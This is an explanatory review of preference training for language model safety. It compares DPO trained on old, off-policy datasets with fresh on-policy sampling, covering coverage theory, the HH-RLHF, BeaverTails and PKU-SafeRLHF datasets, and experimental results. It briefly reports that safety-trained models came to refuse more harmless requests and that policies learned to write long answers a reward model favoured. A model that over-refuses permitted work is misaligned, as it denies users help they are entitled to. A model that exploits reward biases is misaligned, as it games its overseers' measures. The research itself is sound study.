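# Off-policy preference training for language model safety, and whether existing preference data can replace fresh sampling

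## Preference training and where its example responses come from

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually fine-tuned it on instructions paired with good answers. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more likely. Developers use this method to make models more helpful and safer. For example, if a prompt asks for help with a burglary, the answer marked as better declines, and the other explains how to force the lock.

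Such pairs are expensive to collect, so people reuse them. A developer training a new model might have a safety dataset whose answers came from a model of two or three years ago. Most of the prompts are still relevant and most of the labels still correct, but the new model would probably never have written either answer in a given pair. Can the developer train on the old pairs, perhaps after some correction, or must the new model write fresh answers for someone to label?

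Preference training often uses responses written by other models. For example, in *Suan*, a paper on a new training method, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight open families, including Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, on PKU-SafeRLHF. Researchers at Peking University released that dataset in 2024, with answers from small models built on Llama, Meta's open model family.

### From preferences to a training loss

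A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is called a policy and written $\pi(y\mid x)$.

To learn from comparisons, one needs some account of how people make them. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

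$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of three gives 0.95. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older model of choice, in which the labeller perceives each reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward looks larger. The formula follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped.

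A known weakness of the model is that it forces all preferences into one ranking. Zeng and colleagues give an example that no set of scores can reproduce. Three labellers each have consistent preferences, but their pooled votes form a cycle in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one.

The older way of using the Bradley-Terry model has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They fit it by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Then they train the policy to score well, with a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

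$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises disagreement. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and PPO and GRPO are two common algorithms for its second stage. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) therefore stresses that one cannot evaluate or optimise this penalty directly without sampling from the policy during training.

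Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a single prompt, maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's responses, of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$$

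Now define a new distribution that folds the reward into the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one response scores one reward point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000.

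Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models and nothing else. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

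$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $h_w$ is the chosen response's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $h_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so for any pair $h_w$ and $h_l$ are both zero, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the log-probability of one pair's chosen response might have risen by 2 relative to the reference, and that of its rejected response fallen by 3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which gives a preference probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The pair also has less effect on the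 model, because DPO weights each pair by the probability of the wrong ordering, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

The loss would also be 0.47 if the chosen response had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so DPO can lower it while making the chosen response less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Cherednichenko and Klypa observed a marked case when they trained Gemma-2, an open Google model, with DPO.

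The lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Zeng and colleagues repeat a toy case in which the reference model gives two answers with equal probability and never gives a third. The dataset is one pair, with the first answer preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. The KL-penalised objective would rule that policy out, because the penalty on an answer the reference model never gives is infinite. Song and colleagues object that such examples need noise-free labels and unlimited error in the learned reward. But they prove that DPO can fail under milder assumptions, when the dataset has poor coverage of the responses a policy would produce.

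### Whose responses, and when

Two pairs of terms describe the source of training responses, and writers often confuse them. A response is on-policy if the current policy produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as another model, a person or an earlier version of the same policy. Training is offline if it uses a fixed dataset, and online if developers keep sampling and labelling new responses while it runs. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction.

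Training on someone else's old dataset is both off-policy and offline. In the DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues set out, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt in a single round of sampling, labellers compare them, and the model trains on the resulting fixed dataset. This training is also offline, but the data are on-policy at the first step and become off-policy as the model changes.

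Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would prefer to reuse public datasets. For those without access to the model that generated the data, they suggested first fine-tuning the new model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, to bring it closer to the unknown source. Cherednichenko and Klypa find this unconvincing because, in their view, it does not restore the theoretical guarantees that depend on the reference model having generated the data.

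Iterative DPO repeats the single round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each round draws pairs of responses from the latest policy, gets a label for each pair, and minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone. In practice the labels usually come from a reward model. Kim and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, the procedure is only partly online, because the data arrive in batches and the policy changes while it trains on each one, so the responses no longer come from the current policy.

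Fully online training samples new responses at every training step. In the DPO version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the current policy generates several responses per prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is used as chosen and the lowest as rejected, the loss is applied, and the process repeats with new responses. RLHF with PPO or GRPO also samples new responses during training, but it trains directly on the scores and doesn't need pairs.

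Some papers use "on-policy" more loosely. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on hallucination, counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability, regardless of its source. By that standard, part of an old dataset might qualify without new sampling.

### Why generating costs more than scoring

Developers reuse existing responses mainly because generating new ones takes so much processor time. A language model generates text one token at a time, since each token depends on all the tokens before it. A response of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 sequential passes through the network. Scoring an existing response takes a single pass, because every token is already known and the hardware can process all the positions at once. The total arithmetic may not differ much, but during generation the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each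 new token, and it spends much of its time waiting.

DPO on a fixed dataset only has to score existing responses. For each pair it needs the probabilities of two responses under two models, and a developer can compute the reference model's two probabilities once and store them. Fresh data require generating responses, usually several per prompt, and then judging each one. In a small experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew four completions for each of 25,000 openings, which meant generating 100,000 texts for one round of sampling with a model that is tiny by present standards. Fully online training has to generate and judge responses throughout the run, and it must keep a reward model loaded as well. If the labels come from people, the developer also has to wait for the labels.

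### Who wrote the safety datasets

Research on safety training repeatedly uses three public datasets. The responses in each came from a narrow set of models that few people would deploy today.

HH-RLHF is the oldest of these datasets. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built it at Anthropic with 52-billion-parameter models and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid workers chatted with the models, saw two responses at each turn and picked one. Anthropic collected data online only for helpfulness, updating its models about once a week for some five weeks. Of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 used responses from the first model alone, which behaved much like a plain language model prompted with well-behaved example dialogues. The other 2,000 used responses from the same model, but each was the one a reward model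 scored highest among several candidates, most often 16. The harmlessness responses are therefore close to a sample from a single early model. Workers in the harmlessness task also picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues thought this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers pick the less harmful response instead.

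*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its opening questions mainly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. The roughly 30,000 responses in the first release came from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. To get varied answers, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 1.5, so some of the text is unlikely even for Alpaca-7B at ordinary settings. Annotators marked 57% of the question-answer pairs as unsafe.

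*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a later dataset from the same university, collected 166,800 comparisons over 44,600 prompts. The responses came from three generations of Alpaca: Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-7B and Alpaca3-8B. A larger model, Alpaca3-70B, wrote most of the prompts. This model wrote no responses, although *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of data sources for safety training, lists it as a source of them. Ji and colleagues avoided stronger chat models so that other researchers could trace a model's whole training history and repeat the work on one machine with eight GPUs.

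So all three datasets are off-policy for almost any model a developer would train now. How much the data differs from a model's own responses depends on the model's earlier training. Cherednichenko and Klypa first fine-tuned their base models on the Alpaca instruction set, which Ji and colleagues also used for the models behind PKU-SafeRLHF. That probably brought the style of Cherednichenko and Klypa's models closer to the data than a modern chat model's would be.

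The labels also warrant some caution. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on which response was less harmful 61% of the time, and in a check at Anthropic, workers agreed with researchers about 63% of the time.

### Three kinds of mismatch

"Distribution shift" usually means the gap between the responses in the dataset and those the current policy would give. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked two measures as it moved away from the reference model. Its accuracy at identifying the preferred response in held-out pairs kept rising. Its win rate against the reference model, which depends on the responses it writes, rose to a peak and then fell. An RLHF run with GRPO showed no such fall over the range tested. While the policy was still close to the reference, however, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence, so on this dataset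 the mismatch did harm only after the model had moved some distance from the reference. The paper measured win rates, and safety may behave differently.

Distribution shift can also affect the reward model. It is trained on old pairs, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses grow less like those pairs. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Anthropic's weekly updates were partly meant to keep the reward model's training data similar to the responses it had to score.

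Sampling fresh responses from the policy removes the mismatch between the policy and the responses it trains on, but it can widen the gap between those responses and the labelling model's training data. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model trained on existing preference pairs labelled the responses. The method did consistently better with the old responses than with new ones from the policy. The paper's explanation is that the new responses had drifted away from the data the labelling model was trained on.

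Training prompts can also differ from the prompts a model meets later. Wang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests that they used as a jailbreaking test (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). Other language models wrote at least three quarters of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and real attackers may phrase their requests quite differently. Sampling new responses to the same training prompts does not correct this mismatch.

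### How researchers measure safety

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer. Definitions of a harmful answer vary. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade answers to 100 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. With 100 prompts, a difference of two or three percentage points between methods is a difference of two or three answers.

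A judge-rated unsafe rate is the share of a model's answers to a set of test questions that a judge marks as unsafe. The questions need not try to trick the model. The judge may be a person, a general language model or a classifier trained for the purpose, and Ji and colleagues used all three on 140 provocative questions when they tested BeaverTails. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. PKU-SafeRLHF compared automatic judges and found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% of the unsafe answers, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 59%, and the paper's own classifier, which had the advantage of being trained on the same dataset, flagged 94%.

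A model that refuses everything scores well on both measures. Researchers therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. They measure it with test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, like "how do I kill a Python process?" In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF made the models much harder to attack, which suggests that models can still learn something from old data. But the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. The experiments did not include a comparison with fresh responses, so it is unclear how much of these problems came from the age of the data and how much from DPO itself. With $\beta$ as low as 0.01, one DPO model's text degenerated so badly that its attack success rate was meaningless.

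## The case for training on the model's own fresh outputs

The main argument for fresh sampling is that a fixed dataset can only correct behaviour that appears in it. Preference training changes what a model writes, and some of the new behaviour may be rare or missing in pairs collected before training began. If the developer samples from the current model, any bad habit it has picked up appears in the sample as often as the model shows it, and a labeller can mark it as worse. Proofs and experiments both support this argument.

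Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests almost every time, but once in 10,000 responses gives one type of harmful answer, such as a refusal followed by the instructions anyway. If a developer samples 10,000 pairs of responses, the harmful type will appear about twice among the 20,000 responses, and roughly one such dataset in seven will contain no examples of it. If the harmful type then rises to 5% of the model's responses during training on these pairs, the dataset will still have about two examples, while a new sample of 20,000 responses would have about 1,000.

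Under the formula behind DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of only about 0.63 reward points in favour of the harmful type of response raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 5%. Two labels do little to prevent such an error. If the refusal is truly better by one point, a Bradley-Terry labeller still picks the harmful answer 27% of the time, so there is a 47% chance that at least one of the two labels is wrong.

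### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues turn this worry into two definitions. Both compare a policy with the reference model, which they assume also wrote the pairs. Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

In words, no policy may give any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as often as the reference model does. Local coverage sets the same kind of limit, but only for policies that stay near the reference model:

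$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$$

In the example, the trained model gives the harmful type 500 times as often as before, so any constant that covers this model must be at least 500. Global coverage must also include a policy that gives only the harmful type, so its constant must be at least 10,000.

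With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens, so the reference model must give some of them a probability of $10^{-2500}$ or less. Taken literally, then, global coverage never holds with a useful constant for whole responses. But real training reaches only a small part of the possible policies, so the practical concern is how little data covers the responses that training might promote.

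### Why DPO can fail where RLHF does not

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage using a case like Zeng and colleagues' toy example, with two answers that the reference model gives and a third that it never gives. They assume that DPO does almost perfectly on the answers it has seen, so that the reward implied by the trained policy differs from the true reward by only a tiny amount $\delta$. Suppose the implied reward is too low by $\delta$ for both answers. The trained policy then assigns each one $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times the probability it has under the ideal policy. The ideal policy gives only these two answers, so the lost probability must go to the third.

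With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.005, the third answer gets about 5% of the probability. The dataset has no information about whether that answer is harmless or dangerous. As in the toy example, the KL penalty is infinite, so the policy scores minus infinity on the KL-penalised objective.

This case is somewhat artificial, because a real language model gives every response some probability, however small. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that it depends on events with probabilities close to zero, and they construct an example of failure under more ordinary conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best response makes up more than half of the data. A poor response happens to win the only comparison it appears in. DPO treats this label as no less reliable than any other and keeps raising the poor response's probability relative to its rival's. They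 prove that, for any dataset size and any value of $\beta$, the resulting policy has about a 10% chance or more of falling over 0.15 short of the best available policy in average reward.

RLHF avoids the first failure because its objective limits how far the policy can move. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference model itself scores at least $-R'$ on the objective, since it pays no KL penalty. The trained policy has to do at least as well, and its average reward cannot exceed $R'$. So the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ can be at most $2R'$, which gives

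$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The policy therefore stays in a region where local coverage is enough. If the learned reward has mean squared error $\epsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the RLHF policy falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The corresponding bound for DPO has $C_{\text{glo}}$ in place of $C_{\varepsilon}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for RLHF is never worse than the one for DPO.

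Enforcing the limit requires samples from the policy, because the penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's own responses. In the example, the 5% of responses that have become harmful raise this average by 0.31, and a developer who samples from the model will see the increase. In the old dataset, the same type of answer makes up two responses in 20,000. The forward KL divergence needs no new samples because it averages over the reference model's responses, but for the same reason it barely changes. DPO computes neither average and uses only the probability ratios on its existing pairs.

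The separation relies on the reward model being bounded: if it could give the unseen third answer an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way. That assumption is reasonable, since developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. But the local constant can be enormous. With $R'$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy may make a response nearly 500 million times as likely as before. The RLHF in this theorem also learns its rewards from the same old pairs, so the fresh samples keep the policy close to the reference model without adding information about which answers are harmful. Some researchers therefore credit the separate reward model for much of the benefit. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, uses fresh samples only for the penalty and leaves them unlabelled.

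### What new labels add

Kim and colleagues study a stronger form of fresh sampling, in which every new pair also gets a new label. They ask how many labelled pairs a learner needs to reach the policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective.

To get a precise answer they simplify the language model. A list of $d$ numbers, called features and written $\phi(x,y)$, describes each response. Training can reach only policies of the form

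$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ and leaves the features alone. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the ideal policy has this same form, with weights $\theta^*$ within a distance $R$ of the start. There are also two technical conditions: the ideal policy's responses vary in every feature direction, and coverage changes fairly smoothly as a policy approaches the ideal. The error is the distance between the learned weights and $\theta^*$.

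Coverage here is measured over features rather than single responses. It is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every feature direction, the ideal policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones. $C$ is large when the sampled responses rarely differ in a direction where the ideal policy's responses do, and it can grow exponentially with $R$.

Their lower bound applies to a learner that has only $n$ labelled pairs from the starting policy. Any such learner has an expected error of at least order $\sqrt{C/n}$ on some ideal policy, ignoring the number of features. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs around $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. The proof constructs a family of possible ideal policies and a starting policy that rarely produces the responses that would distinguish them.

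This bound is a serious problem for anyone hoping to rely on existing pairs, because it covers every procedure that takes the labelled pairs and returns a policy. That includes DPO, as well as methods that add importance weights to the pairs, discard doubtful ones, re-rank them or soften their labels. If the responses came from a different model, $C$ has to measure how well that model's responses cover the ideal policy. $C$ may well be larger for a safety dataset written by small models several years ago.

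The one way re-ranking can avoid part of the bound is to use a judge with information that the original labels lack. Kim and colleagues note that with exact reward scores instead of noisy preferences, a learner in their setting could recover $\theta^*$ from a modest number of responses, with no repeated sampling. But in the hardest cases of their proof, each response has its own feature, so even perfect scores on the existing data give no information about a missing response. A better judge can reduce the effect of noisy labels, but someone still has to generate the missing responses.

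On-policy DPO, their name for iterative DPO, gets past the lower bound because it draws its later pairs from better policies. Their version uses $n$ new pairs per round, an exact labeller, and the original starting policy as the reference model throughout. If the weights are within a distance $r_k$ of the ideal before a round, then after it they are within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

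up to a logarithmic factor. $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of the ideal policy by any policy within distance $r$ of it, and it shrinks as $r$ shrinks. A first batch of around $C$ pairs moves the policy closer to the ideal. The next batch then contains more of the responses that matter, so the same number of labels reduces the error further. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. The error falls by a constant factor in each round, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

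To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, training on the original pairs takes roughly $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while on-policy DPO takes roughly $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At an error of 0.1, that is 100$C$ labels compared with 2.3$C$, and at 0.01 it is 10,000$C$ compared with 4.6$C$.

In the full formula, the number of labels on-policy DPO needs scales with the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. At very high accuracy it therefore also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, though without the factor of $C$. With $R = 5$, $C = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives about 39,000 labels, compared with a million for off-policy DPO. These counts omit constants in the thousands and factors that depend on the number of features, so they show how label requirements grow but are unsuitable for planning the size of a dataset.

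Fresh sampling also needs about $C$ pairs at the start. Earlier theoretical work shows that this is true of any learner starting from $\pi_0$, online or offline. In the example, someone must see the harmful answer before they can label it, and at first it appears once in 10,000 responses. Under a slightly stronger condition on how coverage improves, Kim and colleagues find that the best plan is a large first batch, smaller batches in the middle, and a large final batch for precision.

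It is uncertain how much of this applies to real models. The theory keeps features fixed, whereas a neural network's features change during training. It also treats a whole response as a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens, and assumes that some policy in the allowed family is exactly right. The lower bound describes the worst case. If refusing one kind of request teaches a model to refuse many others, as often seems to happen, old pairs may be much more useful than the bound suggests.

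The exact labeller is perhaps the most important simplification. With a reward model as the labeller, training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. He et al. similarly conclude that, as the number of on-policy samples grows, the difference between the objectives of online DPO and RLHF shrinks to zero, and online DPO takes on the reward model's errors. A reward model that was trained on only two examples of the harmful type may mislabel all 1,000 in the new sample.

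### What experiments have found

For some time the main evidence on this question came from experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used T5X models, which were small and already dated. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement to relabel four public datasets, which covered summaries, general chat, and the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data. For the offline runs, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they first trained a separate preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label new responses from the policy at every step. Both kinds of run used IPO, a loss related to DPO that pushes the gap between chosen and rejected responses towards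 a fixed target.

Online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was smaller for chat and for harmlessness, the only safety dataset in the study, than for summaries and helpfulness.

The researchers then tested several explanations, including that online training simply covers a wider variety of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy offline on them. Although this policy learned from the same responses, it did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date without much effect.

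This result counts against a theory based on coverage alone, since the shuffled data covered everything the online run did. The theory fits other runs better. When the researchers replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data also came closer to the online result on two of three tasks, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in today's much larger models than it did in these.

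The team also trained offline on pairs generated by the final online policy. Although that policy was much stronger than the starting model, the result barely improved on the starting model. Offline training benefited most from having at least one response in each pair come from the starting model. A developer who replaces an old safety dataset with answers from the best available model could have the same problem, because those answers may be just as far from what the model in training would write.

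Tang and colleagues used each policy as a classifier, checking whether it raised the probability of the preferred response in a pair by more than that of the rejected one. Offline policies classified 60–70% of the original pairs correctly and online policies slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to response quality. Both kinds of training also showed likelihood displacement, offline training more so. As in He and colleagues' run on HH-RLHF, accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to whether the model's own answers are improving.

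*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests a different explanation for the DeepMind results: offline methods fall behind because their penalty for straying works badly when all the data are off-policy. This fits Song and colleagues' argument about reverse KL. If this explanation is right, a better penalty might recover part of the benefit of fresh sampling without new labels.

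Newer experiments use more capable models and show larger differences. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses. In the offline runs, all the responses came from the starting model. The same reward model labelled the chat pairs in every run, and a program checked the maths answers.

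| Training method | Generating copy updated | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Maths accuracy (Math500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Updating every ten steps gave almost all of the benefit, and for maths every hundred steps was enough. This agrees with the earlier finding that slightly old responses do little harm. It also makes fresh sampling more efficient, because many processors can generate responses for the next several steps in parallel. The chat figures probably overstate the benefit of online training somewhat, because the reward model gives long answers higher scores and the policies learned to write them, although this version of AlpacaEval corrects for length.

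In Kim and colleagues' own tests, the difference was smaller. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO, or to 45.4% after three rounds of on-policy DPO instead. Off-policy training achieved about 70% of the on-policy gain. It also did slightly better than on-policy training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On a summarising task, the off-policy runs reused the pairs from the first on-policy round, and they stopped improving after one pass and then got worse.

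None of these newer runs measured safety. Most also used offline data from the starting model or one close to it, so they show what happens when a model's own responses go out of date. Training on responses from an unrelated model is a harder case, and the loss could be greater.

Fresh sampling also has drawbacks. *Humanline* (2025) describes wide agreement that online training can reach better results but is slower, less stable and needs more computation. Lanchantin and colleagues saw the variety of their models' word choices collapse during online maths training. They also found that answers shrank to almost nothing unless they updated the reference model along the way. Kim and colleagues warn against a version of that remedy that penalises the policy only for straying from the previous round's policy. This lets it drift further each round, until it gives just one response to each prompt.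 In their tests, REBEL, an on-policy method that works this way, peaked at the third of five rounds, then declined by less than one percentage point.

### Can cautious offline training do the same job?

The main reply to the coverage argument is that DPO makes poor use of its data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute much of this to the KL penalty, which they prove is too weak. In the earlier example, raising the harmful answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 5% increases the KL divergence by only 0.26. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.026 reward points, which a small error in the learned reward easily outweighs.

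They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself over the policy's responses, without the logarithm. In the example this average rises from 1 to about 26, and the same shift costs 2.5 reward points. Putting the new penalty into DPO takes one change to the loss. Where DPO has $\log z$, with $z = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, their method (χPO) has

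$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

When a rare response becomes common, the $z$ term dominates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL penalty allows a response to become about 22,000 times as likely, while the new penalty allows a factor of around 11. Under the new penalty, a response with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 could rise only to about 1 in 1,000.

Researchers call this approach pessimism. Where the data are thin, the method treats responses as if they were poor and keeps the policy close to those the data cover well. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with four possible responses. One is common and decent. Two others, one excellent and one bad, are so rare that they may never appear in the data. The data then can't be used to tell them apart, so training may well favor the wrong one. If each rare response has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and $\beta$ is 0.05, a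 DPO policy trained with this mistake gives the bad response 69% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for a χPO policy trained with the same mistake.

Under χPO's formal guarantee, the number of preference pairs needed depends on how well the data covers a single target policy $\pi^*$, while for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. To do nearly as well as $\pi^*$, χPO needs around $C^{\pi^*}/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $C^{\pi^*}$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over that policy's own responses. This improves on DPO but does not contradict Kim and colleagues' lower bound, because the number of pairs still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

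χPO also assumes that the pairs came from the reference model, which is a bigger problem for anyone with an old dataset. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can fail in the same way as DPO when the pairs came from somewhere else, because staying close to the starting model doesn't help if the dataset covers little of what that model writes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also points out that χPO's guarantee requires knowing the policy that produced the data. A developer using a public safety dataset may no longer have access to that model.

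Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, makes no such assumption. It trains a policy to do well even under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. The resulting loss compares average log-probabilities per token and adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen responses. They prove that POWER competes with the best policy the dataset covers, regardless of where the responses came from.

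Their experiments suggest that the source of the data matters. On pairs written by other models, χPO did clearly worse than DPO, with AlpacaEval win rates of 11% against 19% on one dataset and 13% against 23% on another. On pairs sampled from the model being trained, the two were about equal. The full version of POWER, which also reduces the influence of rarely seen pairs, beat DPO in all four cases, with win rates of 32% and 27% on the pairs from other models. These experiments tested general chat on Llama-3-8B, and again none measured safety.

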